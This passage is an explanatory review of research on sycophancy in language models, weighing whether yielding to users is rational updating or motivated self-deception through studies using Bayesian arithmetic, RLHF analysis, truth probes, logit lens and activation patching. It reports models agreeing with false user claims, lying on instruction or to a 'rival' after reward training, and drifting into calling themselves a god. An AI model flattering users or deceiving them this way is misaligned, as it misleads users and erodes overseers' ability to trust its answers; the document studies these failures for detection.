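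If sycophancy is a form of updating, models that resist users should also resist good evidence. To check this, the researchers added questions that a model first got wrong and had the user or a reliable source suggest the right answer. Across misleading and helpful suggestions, Opus 5 adopted the user's answer 21 per cent of the time and the reliable source's 27 per cent. For Sonnet 5, the rates were 78 and 98 per cent. System prompts warning against sycophancy lowered both rates, although the prompts mentioned only users.

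The last experiment tested whether yielding to users and responding to reliable sources depend on the same weights in two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The researchers used 512 examples of each model yielding to a user to find 1,000 weights, out of billions, whose removal should suppress the behaviour without affecting ordinary answers. Setting these weights to zero lowered Llama's rate of yielding on new questions from 57.4 to 37.5 per cent, while removing 1,000 random weights of similar size left it at 57.4. Removing the selected weights also made Llama less responsive to reliable sources, including when they were right, even though no such source had appeared in the examples. When the researchers repeated the search using only claims from reliable sources, about a third of the selected weights were the same, compared with 70 to 85 per cent when they repeated the original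 search with fresh examples. This suggests that the two behaviours depend partly on the same weights, and that other weights may be specific to yielding to users.

### Would a rational updater behave this way?

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, gives a benchmark. Suppose a question has four options, a speaker is right with probability *p*, and his mistakes fall evenly on the three wrong options. When he says "Sydney", the odds of Sydney against Canberra should be multiplied by

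*p* ÷ ((1 − *p*)/3) = 3*p*/(1 − *p*)

If the speaker is guessing, *p* = 0.25 and the factor is 1, so his remark should change nothing. The factor is 3 if he is right half the time and 27 if he is right 90 per cent of the time.

By this formula, the baseline test's threshold of 0.8 is not very demanding. It guarantees odds of only 4 to 1 in favour of Canberra. If all the remaining probability is on Sydney, a speaker who is right more than 57 per cent of the time could reasonably persuade the model to switch to Sydney. If the model gives Canberra 99 per cent, the speaker has to be right more than 97 per cent of the time.

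The shifts in the small models are much too large to be rational. In the updating study, a user's unsupported false assertion multiplied Llama's odds on the asserted answer by about 270 on average, which would be appropriate if the user were right about 99 per cent of the time. Reliable sources multiplied the odds by about 660, although some of the prompts described them as 90 per cent accurate. These numbers are rough, because a model's output probabilities may be poor measures of its confidence. Still, they suggest that Llama updates too much on assertions in general, and gives an unsupported user's claim nearly as much weight as a textbook's.

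A rational updater should also take into account how much the speaker knows, but not whether the opinion is stated in the first or third person. Wang and colleagues tested both by having the user claim to be a beginner, an intermediate or an expert in the subject ("I am a professor ..., and I believe ..."), then putting the same false opinion in the third person ("A professor ..., and they believe ..."). The table gives the percentage of questions on which each model agreed with the false opinion.

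| Model | User is a beginner | User is an expert | Third person, beginner | Third person, expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 43.0 | 39.5 | 23.5 | 34.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 48.7 | 45.8 | 23.9 | 35.3 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 62.6 | 61.9 | 39.5 | 45.5 |
| OLMoE 1B-7B Instruct | 77.9 | 77.8 | 51.4 | 60.6 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 51.3 | 58.5 | 45.8 | 47.9 |
| OPT 6.7B | 65.0 | 64.3 | 43.1 | 42.7 |
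| Falcon 7B | 91.2 | 88.1 | 77.0 | 70.6 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the user's expertise hardly matters. They report a difference of at most 4.4 percentage points for any one model, but their detailed figures show a difference of about 7 for Pythia. They also report that first-person wording raised agreement by 13.6 points on average, though the average from their detailed figures is about 16.

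The third-person results fit poorly with their explanation for the flat response to expertise, which is that models do not represent it internally. All four Instruct models, which developers have tuned to act as assistants, agreed with a third-person expert 6 to 11 points more often than with a third-person beginner. A rational updater would not respond to other people's expertise while ignoring the user's. A model with a motive to agree with the user might, since that motive applies regardless of the user's expertise.

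The evidence for this pattern is mixed. When Kumarappan and Mujoo raised the user's claimed standing in four steps, from uncertain to authoritative, Llama yielded about 16 points more at each step. Wang's group found no benefit from claimed expertise in the same model. The results might differ because Kumarappan and Mujoo's scale mixes confidence with expertise, or because they used questions that Llama had answered confidently.

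A more direct way to separate evidence from motive is to have the user express a wish. "I'd be pleased if you said B" gives no reason to think that B is true. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad included such wishes in their tests of the small models. In response, Llama abandoned its correct answer 57.7 per cent of the time and Qwen 73.6 per cent, at least as often as when users stated a belief or expressed doubt in the usual wording. A system prompt warning against sycophancy cut Llama's rate for wishes to 4.3 per cent, but when the user argued for the wrong answer, the same prompt cut the rate only from 89.7 to 79.2 per cent. Yielding to wishes therefore seems partly separate from yielding to arguments. The main weakness of the test is that a model could read "Please let it be B" as an instruction about what to output, and follow it without changing what it treats as true.

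### Models that nobody trained to please

If the motive comes from training on human approval, models without that training should lack it. A base model has learned only to predict the next token of text. Developers turn it into an instruction-tuned model with further training, usually including reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare replies and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer.

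Kumarappan and Mujoo compared base and instruction-tuned versions of four model families, using only questions that both versions answered correctly with a probability above 0.8. Three other AI models all argued for the same wrong answer, and their arguments were shown with the models' names, without names, or as if they were the tested model's own earlier replies. In 10 of the 12 resulting comparisons, the base model yielded at least as often as the tuned one. Both versions of Qwen yielded on 4.8 per cent of questions when the other models were named. When the arguments appeared as Qwen's own earlier replies, the base version yielded on 92 per cent and the tuned version on 37.9 per cent.

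Models therefore tend to adopt wrong answers from the prompt even before anyone trains them to please. But a model might follow simulated colleagues for different reasons than it follows its user.

Three of the seven models that Wang and colleagues tested (Pythia, OPT and Falcon) are base models, which have had no approval training. First-person wording raised agreement by about 16 points on average in these three, the same as in the four Instruct models, so approval training can't explain this increase. Text prediction might explain it. If a writer says "I believe the answer is B" and an answer comes next in the document, it will probably be B, because the same person is still writing. The answer is harder to predict after "They believe the answer is B", because the writer may disagree.

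Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, explain mathematically what approval training adds. (Itai Shapira is the first author of both this paper and the updating study.) RLHF typically rewards replies that people prefer and penalises the model for moving too far from where it started. In the ideal solution, the new probability of each reply is proportional to its old probability times e^(β*r*), where *r* is the reward for that reply and β measures how hard the training pushes. Let *p* be the starting model's probability of agreeing with a false claim. Let *m*₁ be the average of e^(β*r*) over replies that agree, *m*₀ its average over replies that correct the user, and *Z* its average over all replies. Training then changes the probability of agreeing by

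*p*(1 − *p*)(*m*₁ − *m*₀)/*Z*

Training multiplies the odds of agreeing by *m*₁/*m*₀. If this ratio is 2, a model that agreed half the time will now agree 67 per cent of the time, while one that agreed 1 per cent of the time will agree about 2 per cent. Training of this kind therefore amplifies an existing tendency to agree and does little where the starting model rarely agrees. With strong training, a few agreeable replies with very high rewards can increase agreement even if agreeable replies don't get higher rewards on average. Shapira and colleagues found that rewards often favoured agreement and that this changed the models' behaviour in every set-up they tried.

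This is compatible with the base-model comparison, although the two seem to conflict. In both, the tendency begins before approval training. Instruction tuning also includes other kinds of training, which may reduce yielding more than human feedback increases it, and the net effect could differ between colleagues and users.

Updating and motive are hard to tell apart because, in the formula, a reward for agreement multiplies the odds of "Sydney" by a constant, just as evidence would under Bayes' rule. Researchers couldn't tell from a single prompt whether a factor of 10 came from trust in the speaker or from a trained preference for agreeing with him. They have to see what the factor depends on. It behaves like evidence if it grows with the speaker's reliability, and like a motive if it depends on whether the speaker is the user or on what he hopes to hear.

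### Why an error without a motive is not self-deception

Both accounts of self-deception require a motive. Davidson's Carlos dreads failing his driving test, and Mele's account drops the requirements of an intention and a true belief but keeps the motive. Suppose a model answers "Sydney" only because it gives too much weight to anything its prompt asserts. It would give the same answer if the claim came from a stranger or a misprinted atlas. Nothing about Canberra is unwelcome to it, so on Davidson's account it has no reason to turn away from the truth. On Mele's account, its mistake is an unmotivated bias, which in a person would be gullibility.

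The motive need not be a desire for approval, but it has to favour one answer because of what someone wants to be true, as it does in Allison's case. The requirement would be too easy to meet if it included a motive to stay consistent with the prompt, which a model might be said to have because it predicts text. Every error that training produces would then count as motivated, and self-deception would no longer differ from a mistake.

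Researchers can screen out ignorance and ordinary updating before they look inside a model. They would keep a question such as the capital of Australia only if the model reliably answers "Canberra" when nobody gives an opinion, still answers "Canberra" when the user's equally knowledgeable brother says Sydney, but answers "Sydney" when the user says so. This would exclude many apparent cases. In Wang's figures, Llama agreed with an expert user on 45.8 per cent of questions and with an expert third party on 35.3 per cent, so about three-quarters of its agreement did not depend on the speaker being the user. None of these studies chose its questions this way, and a truth signal found in a wider set of questions could come from a model that is merely credulous.

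## Reading the truth with probes while the model answers falsely

When a model agrees with a user that Sydney is the capital of Australia, its outputs can't show whether it still encodes Canberra as the capital. A probe might show this, but only if the researchers know what the probe detects, which depends mostly on its training examples.

### Training a truth probe

For each labelled statement, such as "Paris is the capital of France" (true) or "Berlin is the capital of France" (false), researchers have a list of activations from one layer, *x*. The rule they fit to separate the two groups is usually a logistic regression, which turns the list into a probability that the statement is true:

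P(true) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*w*·*x* + *b*)))

The probe computes *w*·*x* by multiplying each number in *x* by its weight and adding the results. The constant *b* shifts the total up or down. A total of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a total of 2 gives 0.88, and a total of −2 gives 0.12. Fitting the probe means finding weights that give true statements high probabilities and false ones low probabilities, usually with a penalty on large weights to keep the probe from memorising its examples. The weights define a direction in the space of possible activations, which researchers often call a truth direction.

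The probe must then work on statements it has not seen. Long, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, trained each probe on 5,000 statements and tested it on another 5,000. They kept whole topics out of training so a probe could not succeed by learning which words go with true statements about, say, chemical elements.

Training a probe on too few examples can make a truth signal look weaker than it is, especially in small models. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, trained truth probes on seven sizes of the Qwen2.5 model with between 32 and a million labelled examples. To get halfway from guessing to its best performance, a probe needed about 8,200 examples in the smallest model (half a billion weights) but about 240 in the largest (72 billion). The best AUROC rose with model size, from 0.82 to 0.94.

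To test for truth retention, researchers take the finished probe to the pressured conversation:

1. They choose a question that the model answers correctly without pressure.
2. They add the user's remark, let the model answer "Sydney", and record the activations at the layer where they trained the probe.
3. They apply the old weights to these activations without refitting them.
4. They do the same for conversations that end in a correct answer, and compute how well the probe's scores separate the two groups.

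Researchers also have to decide where in the conversation to apply the probe. A probe at the last token before the answer can show what information is available when the model selects its next word. A probe on the answer itself can show whether the model's activations mark "Sydney" as false once the word is there. The falsehood could be detectable at the later position but not the earlier one if the model represents the answer as false only after producing it.

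### The truth and the coming answer

A capable model answers ordinary questions correctly, so a probe trained on them may learn to detect the answer the model is about to give rather than the true answer. Such a probe will still pass every test on new ordinary questions. But when pressure leads the model to answer falsely, the probe will label the false answer as true.

To illustrate the problem, suppose a model answers yes/no questions and has only two numbers in its activations. The first is 1 if the true answer is yes and −1 if it is no. The second is 2 if the model is about to answer yes and −2 if it is about to answer no. On ordinary questions, which the model answers correctly, both numbers separate yes from no perfectly. But the second is twice as large, so logistic regression with a penalty on large weights gives it twice the weight. The probe's score is then the first number plus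 twice the second.

| Question | User's remark | True answer | Model's answer | Activations | Probe trained on plain questions | Probe trained on both kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is Canberra the capital? | None | Yes | Yes | 1, 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Is Sydney the capital? | None | No | No | −1, −2 | −5 | −1 |
| Is Canberra the capital? | "I'm sure it isn't" | Yes | No | 1, −2 | −3 | 1 |
| Is Sydney the capital? | "I'm sure it is" | No | Yes | −1, 2 | 3 | −1 |

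On the two pressured questions, the probe trained on plain questions ranks the answers backwards, for an AUROC of 0, although the first number still encodes the truth perfectly. If the two numbers had been equally strong, they would have cancelled out, and the probe would have given both questions a score of 0. Its AUROC would then have been 0.5, the same as if neither number encoded the truth. Adding pressured questions to the training data, labelled with their true answers, solves the problem in this example because the second number no longer helps to predict the label, so its weight falls to zero.

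Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, produced the same effect in real models and calls it perfect aliasing. The prompt gives the model a secret, either 0 or 1, and tells it to report the secret truthfully to an ally and report the opposite to a rival. Jayabahu rewarded Gemma 2 9B for doing this until it lied to the rival on every trial. A truth probe trained only on conversations with the ally scored 0.006 on the lies. Adding conversations with the rival to the training data raised the score to 1.000.

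On these trials, the true answer is always the opposite of the one the model should give. A score of 0.006 for detecting the truth is therefore also 0.994 for detecting the prescribed answer, so it can't show that the model no longer represents the truth. The same caution applies when a user presses for a wrong answer and a probe for the correct answer letter scores below chance.

The comparison between the two probes was uneven, since the second had about twice as many examples and had seen labelled lies. A probe might also get a perfect score simply by reading a copy of the prompt, which states the secret. Jayabahu therefore tried a version in which the model had to work out the secret by comparing the lengths of two queues. In this version, a probe on Gemma was at chance up to layer 16 but reached 1.000 deeper in the model, which is hard to explain by copying. However, the model also lied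 much less consistently.

These experiments are evidence that models keep track of the truth when they lie, at least in a simple game. They also suggest a precaution for experiments on sycophancy. If the model answers correctly before the user objects, that answer is still in the conversation, so a probe might find the truth by picking up a copy of it. The Canberra question avoids this problem if the user names Sydney before the model has said anything.

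Some probes are designed to predict the model's answer. *Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) studied reasoning models, which write out their steps before answering. It trained probes on activations at the end of each sentence to predict how much more probable the correct answer was than the user's wrong one. The best probe explained 74 per cent of the variation. Such probes can help anticipate a sycophantic answer, but they don't show whether the model still encodes the truth when it gives one. A model that no longer represented Canberra as the correct answer at all would also favour Sydney, and the probe would predict that just as well.

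### Lying on instruction

Instructed lies are a useful comparison because a model can follow an order to lie without deceiving itself. Long and colleagues had models mark factual statements "True" or "False" with an instruction to be honest, an instruction to be deceptive and answer incorrectly, or neither. On simple affirmative statements, the instruction to lie cut Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 97 to 10 per cent and Gemma 2 9B's from 98 to 16 per cent. Mistral 7B did not obey and still got 92 per cent right.

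Probes could predict the instructed answer from Llama's and Gemma's activations under all three prompts, most accurately around layer 14 in Llama and layer 21 in Gemma. Long and colleagues infer that the factual signal remains when the model is told to lie, and that later layers change which word it outputs.

These probes don't establish the inference, though it may be right. When the model is told to lie, the instructed answer is the opposite of the true one, so a probe can succeed by detecting either the truth or the answer the model is about to give. The researchers also trained a separate probe for each prompt, so the probes for honest answers and for lies could both work while detecting different signals.

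Jayabahu shows how misleading it can be to retrain a truth probe for each prompt wording. He gave Llama 3.1 8B instructions about what to tell a rival, in 14 different wordings, and trained a new probe on the honest answers under each. These probes scored between 0.080 and 1.000 on the rival trials, as if some wordings reversed the truth signal. A single probe, trained under another wording and then left unchanged, scored between 0.875 and 1.000 on the same trials. Under one wording, the new probe and the unchanged probe were both perfect on honest answers, but on the rival trials the new probe scored 0.080 and the unchanged probe scored 0.986.

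Prompt wording can affect the direction a probe learns even when nobody asks the model to lie. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found that adding an instruction to judge whether statements are correct shifts the learned direction and changes how well it transfers to other tasks.

Long and colleagues' second line of evidence comes from sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into a large set of features, only a few of them active at once. In Llama, the features active under the deceptive instruction diverged sharply from those active under the honest one between layers 10 and 16, while the honest and neutral prompts gave similar features throughout. So the order to lie changes the model's processing well before it answers. Some of that change may reflect the order itself, which the model has to encode in order to obey, so the comparison can't isolate how the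 order affects the model's representation of the truth.

### Probes that work on five kinds of truth and fail on sycophancy

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, asked whether one truth direction serves for everything a model treats as true. They collected true and false statements of five kinds:

- definitional ("A triangle has three sides")
- empirical ("Water boils at 100°C at sea level")
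- logical (if A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C)
- fictional ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor")
- ethical, about whether an action is wrong

In most of these, a user asked the model for a fact and the researchers supplied the statement as the model's reply. They averaged the activations at layer 33 of Llama 3.3 70B over the words of the reply. Each probe scored above 0.95 on new examples of the kind it was trained on and also worked well on the other kinds.

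To collect sycophantic answers, the researchers asked the model multiple-choice questions in science, mathematics and medicine, then asked again with a short biography describing the user as an expert who believed a particular answer. The model switched to the user's answer 8.5 per cent of the time. They paired each of these cases with one in which the same expert asked the same question but favoured the model's original answer. The model agrees with the user in both cases, so a probe can't tell them apart by detecting agreement. They kept only cases in which the model had put more than half its probability on its original answer, whether or not that answer was right. Keeping only the originally correct answers gave much the same results.

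The probes trained on the five kinds of truth scored about 0.55 on these pairs, barely better than guessing. The simplest reading is that the expert's opinion has changed what the model encodes, so the model no longer marks the sycophantic answer as false. That would fit either ordinary updating or Mele's kind of bias.

But the worked example also predicts a score near 0.5 for a model that retains the truth, if the probe reads a mixture of truth and something else. In ordinary conversation, true statements are also the ones the model is likely to make. If the probes partly read how expected a statement is, "Sydney" would look both false and expected, and the two could cancel out.

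Another of Ying's datasets supports this suspicion. In it, a user tells the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, so the user expects false statements, and the researchers label the true statements as lies. A probe that detected only truth would score near 0 on these labels, and one that detected only whether a statement met the user's expectations would score near 1. The probes trained on ordinary truths again scored about 0.55.

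When Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all the datasets together, it did well on each of them, including sycophancy. They conclude that the model has a general truth direction, which training on a single kind of truth fails to find. The joint probe does show that sycophantic answers can be detected from the model's activations, but it is less clear that the probe is detecting truth. To do well on every dataset, it has to classify true statements as lies when the user has asked for dishonesty and false statements as lies elsewhere, and a probe that tracked only truth could not do both.

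An experiment on Llama 3.1 8B supports the same conclusion. The researchers shifted the model's activations along the joint direction while it processed 1,024 factual questions. This made the model slightly worse at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, while shifts along most of the directions specific to one kind of truth made it slightly better. The researchers suggest that the joint direction mixes factual truth with variation from sycophancy.

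Training a model to be an assistant seems to widen the gap. In the base versions of Llama 70B and 8B, probes trained on ordinary truths scored 0.74 on sycophantic answers. In the chat versions, they scored 0.62 and 0.59. These figures are a little higher than the 0.55 above, partly because the researchers used a stronger penalty on large weights. The 0.74 is modest, but it shows that the multiple-choice format alone can't explain why the probes nearly failed in chat models, and it suggests that the base models retain the truth at least partly.

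The reason the gap widens is less clear. Further training might weaken the signal that marks a sycophantic answer as false, or move it to a direction that the old probes don't cover. Ying and colleagues prefer the second explanation and suggest it may be why chat models are more sycophantic. That suggestion is doubtful, because the base models in Kumarappan and Mujoo's comparisons mostly gave in at least as often as the tuned ones. The result also depends on the method, since the gap appeared in the Qwen models only with the stronger penalty.

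### A known falsehood, or only giving in?

If probes trained on ordinary truths fail, researchers can train one on sycophantic answers instead. That probe will probably detect new sycophantic answers, but in every training example the model both outputs a falsehood and gives in to the user. The probe may therefore be detecting only that the model gives in, which could happen even if the model had completely lost track of the truth.

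Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, trained probes to detect whether Gemma 3 4B gave in or held firm after it had answered a question correctly and a user said, "I don't think that's right, are you sure?" The best probe reached 99.6 per cent accuracy at layer 15, and accuracy was already high in the early layers. The early accuracy is a reason to doubt that the probes were reading factual truth, because *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* reports that truth separates from features such as negation only in the middle layers. A model that gives in also tends to apologise first, and a probe can detect the apology without detecting whether the answer is true.

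Genadi and colleagues then compared their sycophancy direction with one that earlier researchers had found by training probes on truthfulness. If the model represented giving in the same way as stating a falsehood, the two directions should have been nearly opposite, with a cosine similarity close to −1. The average was −0.22. Shifting activations along the truthful direction made the model more accurate before and after the challenge but no less likely to abandon a correct answer, while shifting them along the sycophancy direction made it keep its answer more often. This result is stronger evidence than the cosine, because Ying and colleagues found that ordinary cosine similarity is a poor guide to whether two probes detect the same thing. It explains only 56 per cent of the variation in how well probes transfer, while a version that discounts directions in which activations hardly vary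 explains 98 per cent.

Opinions provide a cleaner test, because a model can give in on them without saying anything false. Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, collected conversations in which a model either corrected a user's factual mistake or declined to take sides on an opinion, and the user then pushed back. They trained one probe to detect giving in on facts and another to detect giving in on opinions, and tested each probe on both kinds of conversation.

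| Model | Trained on facts, tested on facts | Trained on facts, tested on opinions | Trained on opinions, tested on opinions | Trained on opinions, tested on facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.91 | 0.61 | 0.92 | 0.70 |

In Gemma, the probe trained on facts works almost as well on opinions, where there is no fact to get wrong, so it must mostly detect the act of giving in. In Llama, the same kind of probe loses most of its power on opinions, so it may detect falsehood or just the vocabulary of factual corrections. Baez and colleagues balanced the length and phrasing of the conversations but acknowledge that subtler differences probably remain. We can't tell from either result whether the model retains the truth.

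Conversations in which the user rightly corrects the model's mistake may not show whether a probe detects falsehood or just giving in. The model gives in and ends up with a true answer, but if it had the fact wrong, it might encode that answer as false. A probe that fired in these cases could therefore still be detecting something the model represents as false.

Wu and Wei avoid the problem by keeping the agreement constant. They took pairs of statements that differ only in the final answer, such as which branch of the American forces a man served in, and turned each statement into a conversation in which a user makes the claim and the assistant agrees. Because the assistant agrees in both conversations, a probe that separates the true claim from the false one can't be detecting the agreement. The probes made steadily fewer errors on these conversations as model size increased, as they did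 on plain statements. This supports truth retention in a limited sense, because probes can still identify a false claim when the reply endorses it. But the researchers wrote the replies, and the models were base models that only processed them. A model that generates "Sydney" itself might be in a different state.

Pandey found that probes trained on sycophantic answers also detect lies, and that they keep working after the model has been trained on preferred replies to reduce sycophancy. A probe that detected only deference to the user should do neither, so these results favour a signal of falsehood. They seem to conflict with Ying's, whose sycophancy probe transferred poorly to ordinary statements, scoring 0.60 on definitional ones. The two sets of results could be reconciled if Pandey's probes detect a departure from what the model would otherwise have answered. Lies and sycophantic answers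 both involve such a departure, but a false statement that researchers put into a reply need not. Detecting the departure would require some trace of the original answer, but perhaps not a judgment that the new one is false.

The opposite strategy is to train the probe only on neutral claims, so that it cannot learn what giving in looks like. *The Hypocrisy Gap* (2026) used such a probe in a score meant to measure how far a model's explanation of its answer departs from what the model encodes as true. The score detected sycophantic answers with an AUROC of 0.73 in Gemma 2B, 0.59 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.55 in Qwen3 1.7B, where it was indistinguishable from guessing. The Gemma result favours the view that the model retains the truth, though part of the score may reflect the wording of the explanations.

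### When the truth direction reverses

The best evidence that a truth signal can change during a conversation comes from Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*. They wrote yes/no questions and ran Gemma 3 27B on each with both possible answers filled in, taking the activations at the word "Yes" or "No". A probe trained on basic facts then gave every answer a score, φ, which is the total *w*·*x* + *b* before its conversion into a probability. They summarised the scores in a margin:

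margin = Σ [φ(*q*, *a*⁺) − φ(*q*, *a*⁻)]

The sum runs over the questions *q*, where *a*⁺ is the factual answer and *a*⁻ is the non-factual one. Suppose the question is whether Canberra is Australia's capital. If the probe gives "Yes" a score of 2 and "No" a score of −1, the question adds 3 to the margin. If the scores later change to −0.5 and 1, it adds −1.5, and the direction now places the false answer on the side where true answers used to be.

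The user announced that it was opposite day and that the model should answer every question with the opposite of the truth. After a few example answers, the margin reversed, and the probe ranked false answers to new science questions above true ones. The researchers suspected that the probe had learned which answer was appropriate in the conversation, the confound in the worked example, so they retrained it on questions from both ordinary conversations and opposite day, always with the true answers as labels. Gemma answered only 12 per cent of the general factual questions correctly on opposite day, so its answers differed from the truth in most of the new examples.

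The retrained probe still reversed in longer conversations. In one, the model discussed whether it was conscious. In another, it described the spiritual power of chakras (energy centres in some Indian traditions) and ended up calling itself a god. By the end of each, the margin was negative for questions about the conversation's topic but still positive for general facts. The model's answers followed the same pattern. Its accuracy fell only from 99 to 95 per cent on general facts, but from 78 per cent to zero on the questions about chakras.

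Stories had much less effect. After the model had apparently written a science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun, the margin for questions about that subject hardly moved. A story about a language model that becomes conscious moved the margin somewhat more, but still less than the conversations did. The large shifts came when the model took part in a conversation as someone who held the false claims, so having those claims in the prompt isn't enough to produce them.

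For chakras, this is better evidence that the model lost the truth signal than that it kept it, because a probe built to withstand one kind of false answering no longer found the truth where it used to be. It also looks more like a change in what the model treats as true than a lie to the user, because lying should not change the model's own record of the facts. The consciousness questions are weaker evidence because people disagree about the right answers.

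Lampinen and colleagues instead favour the interpretation that the model's activations adapt to the role it is playing and don't reveal anything as settled as a belief. When they had two copies of a model argue for and against their own consciousness, the margin swung back and forth with each speaker. Carlos, by contrast, should not change his mind every time someone else speaks once he has persuaded himself that he will pass his driving test. In the chakra conversation, they added a single exchange in which the model criticised its earlier replies, and the margin moved a good part of the way back towards the truth. The model could evidently still recover the truth, but it could have retrieved it again from its weights without having kept it in its activations throughout.

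These conversations also differ from ordinary sycophancy. The researchers mostly replayed scripts that Gemma had not written, although a conversation with Gemma itself gave similar results. No user pressed the model to abandon an answer it had just shown it knew. The probe also read the activations after the "Yes" or "No", so it measured how the model processed an answer already in the conversation, which may differ from what leads the model to choose that answer.

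The reversal might also be a failure of the probe. A clearly negative margin means the direction still separates true answers from false ones, but in reverse, so information related to the truth has not disappeared. In a similar case, Jayabahu trained a probe on both honest answers and lies, and its score fell to 0.282 when he applied it to the version of his game where the model had to infer the secret. New probes trained on that version reached 1.000.

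Researchers could check by training a new probe inside the chakra conversation. They would have to train it on general facts, which the model still gets right, as well as chakra questions, which it now gets wrong. If they used only chakra questions, the probe could score perfectly by reading the model's answer and reversing it.

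## Tracing the layer at which the false answer takes over

A probe detects whatever distinguished its training examples, which may not be the truth. Two other methods don't need labelled examples. The logit lens shows which answer a model would give if it stopped at an early layer, and activation patching shows which layers' activations affect the answer. Together they can help establish whether a model first favours Canberra and then switches to the user's answer, Sydney, or favours Sydney from the start.

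The experiments mostly use multiple-choice questions, worded so that the model's next token is a letter. Suppose the options are (A) Sydney, (B) Melbourne, (C) Perth and (D) Canberra, and the user says he believes the answer is A. The activations at the last token of the prompt matter most, because the model computes its letter from them.

### Stopping the model early

To produce a token, a model rescales the residual stream after the last layer and multiplies it by a matrix that gives every token in the vocabulary a score, called a logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities, by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing by the total. The logit lens applies the same steps to the residual stream after an earlier layer *l*:

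*p*ₗ = softmax(*W* · Norm(*h*ₗ))

Here *h*ₗ is the list of numbers at the last token after layer *l*, Norm is the model's final rescaling, and *W* is its final matrix. Researchers usually look only at the four answer letters in the vocabulary.

Wang and colleagues turned the four logits into what they call a Decision Score. For an option *x* at a given layer,

DS(*x*) = (logit of *x* − lowest logit) / (highest logit − lowest logit)

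The denominator also includes a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero. Suppose that at some layer Canberra has a logit of 6, Sydney 9, Melbourne 3 and Perth 4. The lowest is 3 and the highest is 9, so Canberra scores (6 − 3)/6 = 0.5 and Sydney scores (9 − 3)/6 = 1.

The score gives the order and relative spacing of the options but not how strongly the model favours one. With these logits, Sydney has a probability of about 94 per cent and Canberra about 5. If we divide every logit by 100, the Decision Scores stay the same, but each option has a probability of about 25 per cent. On a single question, an option can therefore score 1 in an early layer even though the model barely favours it. Averaging over many questions helps, because accidental leads tend to cancel out.

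### An answer that never forms

Wang and colleagues applied the lens to two of the seven small models that had often agreed with wrong opinions, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. In the first ten of Llama's 32 layers, neither the correct answer nor the user's had a clear lead, whether or not the prompt included an opinion. At around layers 16 to 19, the correct answer pulled ahead in the runs without an opinion, while the user's answer pulled ahead in the runs with one. In Qwen, the shift came at about layer 22.

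Wang and colleagues also measured how much the two runs' probabilities differed at each layer, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. The divergence rose only after the Decision Scores had shifted. They conclude that sycophancy has two stages, a change in the preferred output followed by a deeper change in the model's representations. But they calculated the divergence from the lens's output probabilities, and it grows as a model becomes more certain. If one run favours Canberra over Sydney by 51 to 49 and the other favours Sydney by the same margin, the divergence is about 0.0008. If both margins are 99 to 1, it is about 4.5. The second stage may just be the model becoming more certain of an answer it had already selected.

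When the prompt contains the user's opinion, the model doesn't form a strong preference for the correct answer at any layer. Wang and colleagues write that the opinion prevents this preference from emerging. That fits badly with their paper's title, which describes truth as "overridden" and so suggests that the model reaches the right answer and then loses it. The knowledge that makes the model answer "Canberra" to the plain question is still in its weights, which a prompt can't change. But the lens doesn't show Canberra taking the lead at any layer and then losing it to Sydney.

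This is some evidence against the pattern of Davidson's Carlos, who first recognises that he will probably fail and then works to believe otherwise. It fits more easily with Mele's account, in which bias can keep a person from ever reaching the true belief. It would also fit a model that simply treated the user's word as evidence.

The lens could be missing an early preference, however. Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers*, point out that it can be unreliable because earlier layers often encode information differently from the last one. They used a tuned lens, which first translates each layer's activations with a matrix *A*ₗ and a list of constants *b*ₗ:

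*p*ₗ = softmax(*W* · (*A*ₗ*h*ₗ + *b*ₗ))

Training adjusts *A*ₗ and *b*ₗ so that the result matches the model's final output as closely as possible. In plain runs of Qwen 2.5 7B, this better lens still showed no clear preference in the early and middle layers, then a surge towards the answer the model went on to give. So even without pressure, the model seems to have no early answer for a user to override. But a tuned lens isn't well suited to finding a truth that the model won't output, because it is trained to predict the output.

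A lens that reads only the answer letters can also miss the layer at which a model first favours an option. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) argues that a model answers a multiple-choice question by first picking an option and then connecting it to a letter. The model might therefore favour Canberra for a few layers before "D" became readable.

### Copying activations between runs

Activation patching doesn't require the information to be in a form that the lens can read. To locate the takeover, researchers copy the plain run's activations at the last token into the pressured run, one layer at a time, and record the probability of the correct answer after each patch. They can then calculate how much of the damage the patch undid:

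share restored = (P_patched − P_pressured) / (P_plain − P_pressured)

If Canberra has a probability of 0.9 in the plain run, 0.1 under pressure and 0.5 after the patch, the patch has closed half of the gap. Researchers can also copy activations in the other direction, from the pressured run into the plain one. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) explains that copying plain activations into a pressured run tests whether they are sufficient to restore the correct answer, while copying pressured activations into a plain run tests whether the plain activations they replace are necessary to maintain it.

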